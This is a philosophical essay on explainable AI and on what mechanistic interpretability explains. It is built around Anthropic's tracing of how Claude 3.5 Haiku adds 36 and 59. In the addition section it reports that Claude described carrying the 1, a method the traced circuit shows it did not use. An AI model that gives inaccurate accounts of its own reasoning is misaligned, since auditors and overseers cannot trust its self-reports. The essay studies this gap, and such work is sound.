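# Philosophy of Explainable AI and the Explanatory Claims of Mechanistic Interpretability

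## Opaque models and what mechanistic interpretability claims to explain

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for explaining the outputs or workings of opaque machine-learning models. Most of these models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical units with an adjustable number, or weight, on each connection between them. Developers choose the layout of the layers, the training data and the learning procedure. Training then sets the weights, often billions of them, without anyone choosing their individual values. The finished network may detect disease or write verse without its developers being able to say how.

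Researchers in mechanistic interpretability (MI) try to explain a network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and causal steps that produce it. They describe their goal as finding out how a model actually computes its answers, which is more ambitious than the goal of most earlier XAI research. Whether their results count as explanations depends on what an explanation has to do, a question philosophers of science were debating long before language models existed.

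### Why readable weights are not enough

The owner of a network can read every weight, calculate the output for any input and repeat an experiment exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this position to that of a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move each atom at will. That knowledge and control would not be enough for the physicist to understand the weather.

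Much of this literature uses a definition of opacity that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009 for computer simulations in science. A system is opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all of the system's "epistemically relevant elements". *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) applies this definition to machine learning and clarifies the quoted phrase, which Humphreys left open. For Zednik, an element is something like a step in the process that turns inputs into outputs, and it is epistemically relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another step or the final output.

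On this reading, a network can be opaque even to someone who knows every weight. The weights interact in nonlinear ways, so knowing their values rarely lets anyone predict or deliberately change what the network does. Many networks also learn representations of abstract properties that do not correspond to individual weights, and for most purposes an explanation would refer to those representations. Opacity also depends on the person and the time. A network may be opaque to its users but less so to its engineers, and it may be less opaque next year.

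If "all" in the definition is taken literally, a system is still opaque to a researcher who has found nine tenths of the relevant steps. It seems more useful to treat opacity as a matter of degree. Humphreys also described a stronger condition, essential opacity, in which the agent cannot come to know the relevant elements. But this limit is practical and depends on time, money and computing power, so better tools can change which systems are essentially opaque.

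### Explanation and understanding

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) applies the standard structure of an explanation to neural networks. The explanandum is what someone wants explained, for instance that a model answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. The explanans is what explains it, and a process such as a deduction or a causal story connects the two. On the traditional view, explanation is also factive, meaning that both the explanandum and the explanans must be true. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) gives the usual reason for this condition. Without it, the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things release a special substance, would count as a genuine scientific explanation of fire.

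Understanding, by contrast, is something a person achieves, and a person can have either understanding or an explanation without the other. Páez imagines someone who has often heard, correctly, that greenhouse gases are warming the planet. This person knows why the planet is warming but does not understand why, because they cannot say what would happen to temperatures if human activity stopped or a huge volcano erupted. Conversely, a mechanical model of the solar system may help a viewer understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, even if the viewer could not put the explanation into words. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding must be factive too. Some require only the central beliefs to be true, and others do not require even that.

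The explanandum also varies in scope. A patient or a loan applicant usually wants to know why a model gave one output, while an engineer may want to know how the model works in general. A good answer to the first question can do little to answer the second.

Four philosophical accounts of explanation and understanding in machine learning predate the tracing methods described below. Zednik (online 2019, print 2021) asks which questions an explanation answers, and for whom. Erasmus and colleagues (online 2020, print 2021) ask whether neural networks already have explanations. Páez (2019) and Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) discuss understanding a model and understanding the world through it.

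The XAI methods of the time mostly related inputs to outputs. A heatmap highlights the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a handwritten digit, that contributed most to the result. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) varies an input slightly, records how the output changes and builds a simple approximation of the model around that one case. A surrogate model, often a decision tree, approximates the opaque model's behaviour over some range of inputs. Páez observes that many such methods never open the black box. Zednik discusses two methods that do examine a network's internals, though neither follows a computation step by step. One finds units that respond to recognisable things, and the other trains a second classifier to read information out of the network's internal activity.

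### How mechanistic interpretability works

Two companion papers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, document one version of the method in detail. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the procedure, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024.

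Mechanistic interpretability begins with a search for parts of a network that can be used in explanations. Individual neurons are poor candidates because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This probably happens because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that respond to something identifiable, such as a topic or a digit. One tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few features from a very large set. Training penalises reconstruction errors and, to keep the result readable, also penalises having many features active at once.

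Anthropic's team used transcoders, which are related to autoencoders but imitate a processing step instead of redescribing a state of the network. A transcoder predicts the output of a block of neurons from its input. Substituting transcoders for the neuron blocks produces a replacement model whose parts are easier to read than the original's. The largest replacement model for Haiku had 30 million features.

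On a smaller test model, the best replacement chose the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back what the replacement misses, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also copy over the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between positions in the text. The corrected model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Because these corrections guarantee the match, it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

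Next comes the tracing of connections. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the strength of the link on a given prompt is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the weight of the paths joining the two. Because the attention patterns stay fixed, these contributions simply add up, and the total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming links. The resulting map, an attribution graph, can have millions of links even for a short prompt. An algorithm prunes it, typically removing nine tenths of the nodes at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then label features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. A set of connected features that together carry out part of a computation is a circuit.

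All of this describes the replacement model, so the graph is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers test it by changing or suppressing features inside the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph. When they asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. They replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model output Sacramento. Some successful predictions are weaker evidence than this, because the technique holds activations in the earlier layers at their altered values, which makes some agreement with the graph automatic. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as their most important evidence.

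Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the whole field by the kind of explanation it seeks, namely explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

- *Model-level* explanations concern the neural network alone, which turns a text into probabilities for the next token. They leave aside the larger system around it, with its search tools, prompts and written-out reasoning.
- *Ontic* explanations cite things that really exist in the network. A handy fiction that helps people to predict outputs does not qualify.
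- *Causal-mechanistic* explanations give the parts, their organisation and their interactions, in a continuous chain from cause to effect. A correlation, a general law or a statement of purpose is not enough.
- *Falsifiable* explanations are ones that some observation could show to be wrong. If Haiku had gone on answering Austin after the swap, the supposed Texas step would have been in trouble.

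They also add a standard for whether an explanation succeeds. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because everyone knows the right answers and researchers can check a feature against every sum in a chosen range. Ameisen and colleagues recorded feature activity on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and traced the model's computation on the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in detail.

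They found that the model adds 36 and 59 along several parallel paths. One path estimates the sum's rough size, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 feeding a feature for a sum near 92. Another handles only the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds one for "the sum ends in 5". A further path carries size at moderate precision. The paths then converge on 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

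The feature for the pair of endings works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for a step of this kind. Before the activation threshold applies, each of the two numbers contributes a fixed amount to a feature's input. Write f(x, y) for the total input when the numbers are x and y. Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

Suppose a feature responded to every sum equal to 5. Both terms on the left would be positive, so at least one on the right would be too, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Therefore, no feature can detect a sum in general directly from the two numbers. An intermediate step has to respond to particular combinations first.

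The interventions mostly supported the graph. When the researchers reversed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path collapsed, the rough-size path stayed largely intact, and the model answered 98. That answer keeps the tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues rightly warn against reading much into the exact figures. The experiments are good evidence that the paths are separate, but weaker evidence about what the model computes when one is damaged.

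The same table entry was also active outside arithmetic exercises, for example on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the team replaced the "6 and 9" feature with a "9 and 9" feature, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. Its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, so the reply described the method taught in schools, not the one the researchers had traced. The researchers suggest that the model learned to give such explanations by imitating those in its training text, while its way of adding arose separately in training. The carrying explanation fails the factivity condition because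 its explanans is false of this computation. It is behaviourally faithful, since carrying the 1 does give 95, but it is not explanatorily faithful.

### How far the method reached

Addition was a favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and the examples they published were successes. They said that even these examples captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs' error nodes also break the causal chain, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition requires to be unbroken.

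Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking B as the correct option. It did not show how the model had settled on 1945, because that part of the computation happened through attention.

It is also uncertain how closely the replacement model's mechanisms match the original's. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graphs correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the results were similar one layer later and diverged over further layers. Features can also be mislabelled, even in arithmetic. From text examples alone, the team first thought the "6 and 9" feature detected sums ending in 5, and they found the mistake only by looking at the full grid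 of sums, which has no equivalent in most other subjects.

An attribution graph explains only one output. To describe how Haiku adds in general, the researchers had to examine the connections between features that hold across all prompts. Most of these made sense for addition, but in other cases they found such connections hard to interpret, partly because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them.

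## Zednik: which questions an explanation answers, and for whom

How much the tracing of 36 + 59 explains depends on what someone wants to know. A shopkeeper checking a bill, an auditor and an Anthropic engineer could each need a different explanation of the answer 95. Zednik sorts such requests into four questions and assesses XAI methods by which questions they can answer. He bases the questions on the work of David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) set out how to explain systems that process information.

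### What, why, how and where

Marr described three levels of analysis. At the computational level, researchers establish which problem a system solves and why solving it suits the system's environment. At the algorithmic level, they describe the steps of the solution, and at the implementational level, they identify the physical parts that carry out those steps. Zednik splits the computational level into separate "what" and "why" questions, which gives him four questions in total.

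Someone who asks *what* a system does wants its transition function f, which assigns an output state to each input state. For a program that scores loan applicants, f gives the value of RISK for every combination of INCOME, D.O.B. and HOME_ADDRESS.

Someone who asks *why* the system does this is asking about the world outside it, where people's incomes and addresses correlate, more or less reliably, with failure to repay. Zednik calls such a regularity f′. Answering the question requires showing that f corresponds to f′. In a well-known but probably untrue story, a neural network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs, but all the friendly tanks stood in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud. The network's f classified every photograph correctly by tracking this difference in weather.

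The answer to *how* is a series of intermediate states s₁, s₂, … sₙ, with the transitions between them, that leads from input to output. This is in effect the program the network runs. For Zednik, the answer to *where* is the set of hardware components in which those states and transitions occur. After a fatal accident with a self-driving car, for example, investigators may need to recover the data its chips processed in the last few moments.

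Zednik matches these questions to six roles that Tomsett and colleagues had distinguished in 2018, also using a loan system as their example.

| Role | In the loan example | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The bank teller who enters an applicant's data and receives the score | What |
| Executor | The back-office employee who decides on the loan | Why |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why |
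| Data-subject | A past applicant whose record is in the training data | Why |
| Examiner | A regulator or auditor | Why |
| Creator | An engineer who builds or maintains the software or hardware | How and where |

So most of these people do not need anyone to open the black box. Zednik thinks this is reasonable for applicants, because they own their personal data but not the data structures and processes inside the system, which belong to the company.

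However, Zednik matches questions to people only loosely. Applicants and regulators may ask where a company stores data, because the law differs between countries. In his conclusion, Zednik also assigns how-questions to examiners, without explaining why. The case of 36 + 59 suggests a reason. Carrying the 1, as Claude says it does, leads to the same output as the paths that Anthropic's researchers traced, so an auditor cannot tell from f whether Claude's account is true and has to ask how Claude computed the sum.

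### Intervening and probing

One way to answer a how-question is to find feature-detectors. Zednik counts an internal variable as a feature-detector if it responds reliably when the feature is present (sensitivity), no other internal variable is similarly sensitive to that feature (relative uniqueness), and the variable significantly influences the system's output (causal efficacy).

His example comes from Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, who studied networks that generate realistic pictures of churches, living rooms and other scenes. They first looked for units whose activity overlapped with the trees, doors or sofas in the generated pictures. But a unit can correlate with trees without causing them, so they also forced sets of units off (ablation) or on (insertion). They defined the average causal effect of a set of units U on a class of object c as

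δ(U→c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)],

where s_c measures how much of c appears in a picture, x_on and x_off are the pictures with the units forced on and off, and E is the average over many pictures and positions.

Ablating the tree units removed trees from the church scenes and left the buildings intact. In conference rooms, ablating 20 of a layer's 512 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but only shrank tables and chairs. Inserting door units into a building added a door in a matching style, but inserting them into the sky had no effect. When the team ablated 20 units that produced visual flaws, people judged the new picture more realistic than the original in 72.4% of comparisons. Ablating 20 random units gave 49.9%, about what chance would give. Zednik thinks creators want this sort of control from an answer to "how".

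His other example comes from *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017). They trained small networks on nested arithmetic expressions, read one symbol at a time, and considered two ways of working out an expression such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). A recursive strategy finishes the inner brackets first (2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1). A cumulative strategy keeps a running total and flips signs where the brackets require it (5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1). Both arrive at −1, but just after reading the 3, a network using the recursive strategy should represent −1, and one using the cumulative strategy should represent 6.

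To find out which, they trained diagnostic classifiers, simple linear models that predict the values expected under each strategy from the network's internal activity, a method now usually called probing. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the values expected under the cumulative strategy and at 0.52 with those expected under the recursive one. But the fit was poor for expressions that nest to the right, such as (a − (b − (c − d))), even though these need less memory under the cumulative strategy. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network only roughly approximates that strategy.

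Unlike looking for feature-detectors, probing still works when a network spreads information across a whole layer. But Zednik considers it of comparatively limited value for answering how-questions, because it does not let anyone intervene. An engineer who can read a 6 out of the hidden layer has not learned what to change to get a different answer. Probing also requires investigators to know in advance which programs the network might be running. Someone who had probed Haiku only for the steps of school addition would have had no reason to look for a separate path that estimates the sum as near 92.

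A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that finding a representation does not establish that it helps to cause the behaviour. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe a probe that used activity from layer 12 of the language model Llama-3-8B to tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. They infer that the model has determined by that layer whether a statement is true. The accuracy shows that a linear classifier can read this information from the layer, but not that any later step of the model depends on it.

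### The four questions applied to 36 + 59

The "what" question is easy to answer without a circuit. The function f assigns 95 to the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and a list of Haiku's answers to all 10,000 sums would describe f over that range.

Circuits are at least the right kind of answer to a "how" question. The features are intermediate states, the links are transitions between them, and the interventions gave some control over the result. But each graph covers only one input, and error nodes and unexplained attention patterns leave gaps in the series of states.

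Finding a feature in a particular layer, as researchers often report doing, does not answer "where" in Zednik's sense, because a layer is a stage in a calculation and has no fixed physical location. Anthropic could move Haiku's weights to different processors in another country, and the "6 and 9" feature would still be in the same layer. Zednik allows an exception when a few units make up a feature-detector and a neuromorphic chip (one whose hardware is modelled on neurons) implements those units directly. Finding the detector then answers both "how" and "where".

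Answering a "why" question requires the investigator to look outside the network. As Ku and colleagues recount, Marr explained the cash register by pointing out that shoppers' expectations of a bill match the rules of arithmetic. For instance, the total should not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the goods. For Haiku, too, the obvious f′ is addition, and correct answers are evidence that f corresponds to it. But as with the tanks, the network may answer correctly for another reason. Ku and colleagues cite an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Anyone who had tested it only on lists of 30 letters would have concluded that it could count. The explanation presumably lies in the text it learned from, because 30 is more common than 29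 in ordinary text.

The citation to the journal *Polymer* is a similar case. The circuit shows that Haiku adds 36 to 1959, but tracing cannot establish that the sum is the right year of publication, because that depends on how the journal numbers its volumes.

### Whether the levels separate

Other authors who apply Marr's levels to language models disagree with Zednik, and with one another, about where circuits belong. Keller and Eisenmann put the study of single neurons at the implementational level and circuits at the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues put neurons, circuits and sparse autoencoders all at the implementational level, and use the algorithmic level for what researchers can infer from behaviour such as patterns of error. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) likewise treats implementation as the level where mechanistic interpretability works best.

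Part of the disagreement is verbal. Authors who compare a network to a brain naturally treat its artificial neurons as the physical substrate, although the real substrate is silicon. But Ku and colleagues also argue, more substantially, that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. A programmer can write down a sorting algorithm without mentioning any particular machine, whereas a trained network's weights are both the only complete description of its algorithm and what carries it out.

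The line between the problem and the algorithm can also blur. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. It identifies one abstract algorithm behind networks with different circuits and places it at the computational level, where Marr put the problem to be solved. Yet the paper also credits Marr's levels with helping to show why earlier analyses of such networks disagreed.

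This objection seems to me more damaging to the names of the levels than to Zednik's questions.

An investigator can still ask whether a finding describes a step in the computation, a piece of hardware or a fact about the environment, and the answer is clear for each finding in the 36 + 59 example.

### Units with several meanings

The uniqueness condition is harder to meet, and single units failed to meet it even in the image generators. Bau and colleagues found that 65 of the 512 units in one layer of the living-room network matched sofas, and 31 of 512 in a dining-room network matched tables or parts of tables. The condition therefore has to apply to groups of units, and Zednik does refer to clusters as well as single units.

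In language models, many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. Keller and Eisenmann describe how, in 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short description of what activates each neuron in the older model GPT-2. The description matched the neuron's behaviour well, with a correlation of at least 0.8, for more than 1,000 neurons, but not for the vast majority.

A neuron with several meanings could still be unique in Zednik's sense. For example, a neuron that responds to both French verbs and numbers ending in 6 might be the only one that responds to numbers ending in 6. But networks probably spread each concept over many neurons, and many would therefore be similarly sensitive to numbers ending in 6. Switching the neuron off would also disturb the network's processing of French verbs, a practical problem that Zednik's three conditions do not cover.

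Some researchers have tried to build networks whose neurons have fewer meanings. Keller and Eisenmann report that one such design, which makes the neurons in a layer compete, led to accurate descriptions of neurons in early layers but less accurate ones in later layers. Few models use this design. Sparse autoencoders, and the related transcoders that Anthropic used, leave the original network unchanged and treat features as the variables instead of single neurons. Ideally, each feature has one meaning.

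The "6 and 9" feature does well by this standard. The grid of sums shows what it is sensitive to, and replacing it changed the predicted date of the *Polymer* article, so it is causally efficacious. Uniqueness is harder to restore. Ameisen and colleagues had to group similar features by hand to make their graphs readable, which suggests that several features often have much the same function. As with the sofa units, the group comes close to being unique, rather than any single feature, and the researchers decide where the group ends. Some features also have no clear meaning, and Keller and Eisenmann give this as one reason the method works on only some kinds of prompt.

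### What single methods leave out

Zednik asks which question each XAI method can answer. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) call the practice of fitting a method to a person and a context "divide and conquer". They accept that it has produced useful tools, such as LIME, which helps people judge which of two classifiers is better, and counterfactual explanations, which show loan applicants what change in their data would have got them the loan. But they argue that no number of such answers adds up to knowledge of how a trained system works as a whole. In their view, safety requires this knowledge because nobody can test a system on every input it might receive.

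One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as important does not explain why it influenced CLIP more than the fruit did. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both pictures and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

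Their main case is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families, and traced the connections leading to those that seemed to detect curves. They then tested these neurons on natural photographs and, because the neurons might have been responding to particular curved objects, on artificial curves with different fills and colours. Finally, they set the weights of a new network by hand, following the algorithm they believed they had found, and the new network responded to the same images in much the same way. The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe its algorithm.

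Kästner and Crook think the success came from coordinating many methods over repeated rounds of hypothesis and test, rather than from any one tool. The hand-built network is particularly good evidence, since it could easily have failed to behave like the original. But explaining a curve detector in the early layers of an image classifier, or tracing one sum with an attribution graph, is far from explaining a whole system. The case supports the narrower conclusion that answers to "how" can help people predict behaviour on new inputs where separate explanations of single outputs do not.

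They consider the objection that large models are too complex, and reply that researchers look for patterns, which may recur many times, and need not examine every parameter. They also consider the objection that biologists do not fully understand brains either, and reply that researchers know a network's design and weights exactly and can run any experiment on it. They concede that the work takes a lot of resources, may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high, and will not predict everything a system does once people are using it.

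Kästner and Crook give examiners a further reason to ask how a system works. They consider knowledge of a system's internal organisation crucial to meeting the European Union's AI Act requirement that the people who oversee high-risk systems understand what those systems can and cannot do.

### Explaining without labels

Zednik concedes at the end that a feature-detector is informative only if people can recognise the feature it detects, and that machine learning may pick up on features too subtle for anyone to name. He observes that many cognitive scientists now explain neural processes with mathematical simplifications, without saying what each process represents. XAI might do the same. An applicant would still be entitled to know why the bank had refused a loan, but a court could hear an expert witness on explanations that only experts can follow.

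If Zednik is right, a circuit can answer a "how" question even if some of its features have no labels. A label is a separate claim about what in the world a feature responds to, and it can be wrong even when the causal links are right. Bau and colleagues found that labellers can disagree. People who saw the images that most activated one unit called it a sofa unit, while an automatic comparison over 1,000 images labelled it "ceiling". Of the 512 units in that layer, only 201 got the same word from at least half of the people who described them.

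In practice, though, current methods depend on labels for more than presentation. The researchers who made Haiku answer "Sacramento" needed labels to know which features to swap and what result to expect. Addition is an exception, because the grid of sums shows exactly when a feature is active and the label is only shorthand for that grid. In reply to a related worry, Kästner and Crook argue that scientists can invent new concepts when existing ones are inadequate, as they have often done in biology.

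The concession also helps some people more than others. An engineer may be able to repair a model using features that nobody can name. But a rejected applicant wants to know whether the decision depended on income or place of birth, and an expert witness could not answer without linking the model's internal states to one or the other.

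## Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher: whether networks already have explanations

Zednik treats opacity as missing knowledge that XAI methods have to supply, whereas Erasmus and colleagues think the explanations are already there. They argue against the common view that a medical AI system becomes less explainable as it becomes more accurate, since accuracy usually takes a more complex network. If doctors can trust only what they can explain, this view oddly implies that the more accurate a system is, the less they can tell whether to trust it. Erasmus and colleagues reply that complexity makes a network harder to understand but no harder to explain.

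### The indefeasibility thesis

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon any less explainable, a claim they call the indefeasibility thesis. The more complex explanation may be worse, or even bad, but it is still an explanation. They defend the thesis for four models of explanation from the philosophy of science.

On the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, an explanation is a sound deduction with at least one law of nature among its premises. For example, a steel bearing rolls across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has put a magnet nearby. An inductive-statistical explanation uses a statistical law to show that an event was probable, as when a mutated BRCA1 gene explains a patient's breast cancer. A causal-mechanical explanation cites the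 processes and interactions that led to the event, as when noise is cancelled because one sound wave meets another with inverted phase. For new mechanists, explaining a phenomenon means describing, without gaps, the entities and activities that regularly bring it about, as when biologists describe how ribosomes and messenger RNA make a protein.

Suppose that x follows from a law L and some observations E. If more detailed laws L₁, …, Lₙ together entail L, then x also follows from them and E, so the longer deduction still explains x. Similarly, a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. In the statistical case, a new fact may change how probable the event was, but the form of the inference stays the same. Irrelevant premises make an explanation worse, but it is still an explanation. For example, someone who explains why salt dissolved and adds that a magician had hexed it has still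 explained it, unless they claim that *only* hexed salt dissolves, because that premise is false.

### A classifier for mammograms

Their main example is a classifier that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to assess breast density, a risk factor for cancer. It is a ResNet-18, an image network with 17 convolutional layers, which scan for patterns, and a final fully connected layer. The researchers trained it on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on 8,977. It agreed with experts on 77% of the test images when sorting them into four categories, and agreement was 90% when the hospital later used it in the clinic.

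A deductive explanation of why the network put image I in class c lists the network's architecture and all its weights, the numbers that encode I, and the rule that the network assigns each image to the most probable class. The classification follows from these premises. A new-mechanist explanation describes the same network as entities (nodes and layers) and activities (the signals they pass on) that lead from the input image to the output. It could also describe the underlying electronics, but Erasmus and colleagues stop at the architecture because mechanistic explanations may end at whatever parts researchers in a discipline consider unproblematic.

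By this standard, Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 had an explanation before anyone traced a circuit, because the weights, which Anthropic holds, and the prompt together entail which answer is most probable. No one could follow the deduction, and Erasmus and colleagues would agree that no one understands it. In their view, understanding requires an explanation plus something that depends on the person, such as the ability to grasp it.

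### Interpretation as a relation between explanations

Interpretation is meant to close this gap. Erasmus and colleagues define it as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand, and they classify interpretations in three ways.

An interpretation is *total* if it changes the explanans, the explanandum and the process connecting them. For example, one might replace an unfamiliar variable v throughout an explanation with "radiologically white tissue". A *partial* interpretation explains the same thing as before with a new explanans or a simpler deduction.

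An explanation is *local* relative to another if it covers only a subset of what the other explains, and the other is more *global*. If a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number, the function h(x) = |x| explains why it outputs 1 for both −1 and 1. Anyone interested only in positive inputs can use the simpler function f(x) = x, which explains the output for 1 but not for −1.

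An interpretation is *approximative* if the new explanation resembles the old one closely enough for the purpose, and *isomorphic* if it has the same structure in a more familiar form. Decision trees show how an approximative interpretation can gradually become isomorphic. A small tree is easy to read but only roughly approximates a network. A tree can be made to match the network as closely as desired, but it then usually becomes enormous, and its only remaining advantage is its familiar form.

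The addition circuit is a partial interpretation because the graph and the list of weights both explain why the model answered 95. It is local compared with an explanation of all Haiku's outputs. It is also approximative because it describes a replacement model and the researchers pruned the graph.

Erasmus and colleagues suggest measuring how well g approximates a network f by the squared difference between their outputs, ∫(f(x) − g(x))² dx. By this measure, the corrected replacement model has zero error on this prompt, but so does the method of adding by carrying the 1. Testing more sums would not distinguish them, because carrying gives the same answer as Haiku whenever Haiku adds correctly.

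Explanatory faithfulness is a stricter standard because it also compares the intermediate steps. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a faithful explanation matches the model's "ur-explanation", their name for the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it learned in training. They hold that this account is unique.

Erasmus and colleagues could adopt the stricter standard, since they accept that similarity depends on what one chooses to compare. Factivity also seems to require it. An approximation that describes steps the network never takes may be easy to understand, but it does not explain how the network reached its answer. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) regards such departures from the truth as a threat to the objectivity of explanations that nobody can avoid entirely.

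### Whether circuits are only interpretations

If Erasmus and colleagues are right, mechanistic interpretability never supplies the first explanation of an output, but only makes an available one easier to follow. Their view has some merit, because the weights already determine the result of every possible intervention. Anyone with enough computing time could have calculated, without a graph, that reversing the "ends in 6" features would make Haiku answer 98.

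But the calculation can be done only once someone has found those features. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes mechanistic explanation as breaking a system into parts (decomposition), establishing which part does what (localisation) and, where possible, rebuilding the mechanism from them (recomposition). Each neuron performs simple arithmetic, from which we can learn little about what it contributes to the whole system. On Rabiza's account, finding units whose contribution is clearer is a large part of explaining the system.

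One of Rabiza's cases is Anthropic's 2023 study of a small language model, in which Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Some features responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language or Hebrew text. A human evaluator who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) shows that findings about circuits depend heavily on the parts used to build them. With circuits built from large components, such as whole blocks of neurons, disabling the circuit for one task damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as on the original task. Circuits of single neurons were specific to a task, but most of the neurons changed from one example to the next.

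A prior question is whether networks are mechanisms at all. A strict mechanist wants an explanation to include every relevant physical part, but most networks exist only as matrix calculations that a chip carries out. Rabiza answers that a description of functional parts can be a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately omits some of the physical structure. He adds that philosophers already treat a Turing machine, a purely mathematical model of a computer, as such a sketch.

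The dispute is about whether an explanation must leave out irrelevant details. Erasmus and colleagues accept that a deductive explanation can contain irrelevant premises, and a complete list of weights includes many that don't affect a model's answer to 36 + 59. Allowing irrelevant details is less plausible for mechanistic explanations. A list of every molecule in a cell would include the ribosomes, but it would not explain how the cell makes proteins. So tracing a circuit interprets an existing deductive explanation, but it can also provide the first good mechanistic one. Erasmus and colleagues do allow for "higher level" mechanistic explanations with more intuitive parts, but they treat these as additions to the explanation by nodes and weights. Rabiza holds that the explanation by nodes and weights has not yet identified the parts that matter.

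### Páez's dilemma

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that the claim that networks are explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is just the set of causes that produced an output, whether or not anyone knows them, because every output has causes. It is false if an explanation is an "explanatory text", a true description that someone can give.

Erasmus and colleagues have to defend the more demanding reading. They reject the view that explanations are simply things in the world, because they do not think people who ask for explainable AI want that. They also say they are concerned with the explanations scientists give.

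Some of Páez's arguments concern laws. Hempel held that a law must be general, and that a statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts does not qualify. Páez argues that a trained network is exactly such a list, of the values of its weights. The function those weights define describes one particular artefact, even though it covers inputs nobody has tried yet, and Hempel did not allow laws to refer to particulars. The objection therefore seems sound against the deductive-nomological version, though this matters less because few philosophers still accept that model, which Páez himself calls a museum piece.

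Páez is equally critical of the other models. A statistical law that the classifier is usually right does not explain how it reached a particular result. He says causal talk is only an analogy, because nodes pass numbers to each other, not physical quantities. Yet researchers can set an internal value and observe a change in the output, which is the kind of dependence James Woodward's theory of causal explanation requires. Páez suggests that a theory like Woodward's would have suited networks better. Erasmus and colleagues had set it aside because it also requires explanations to be deep or satisfying, which they do not think affects whether something is explainable.

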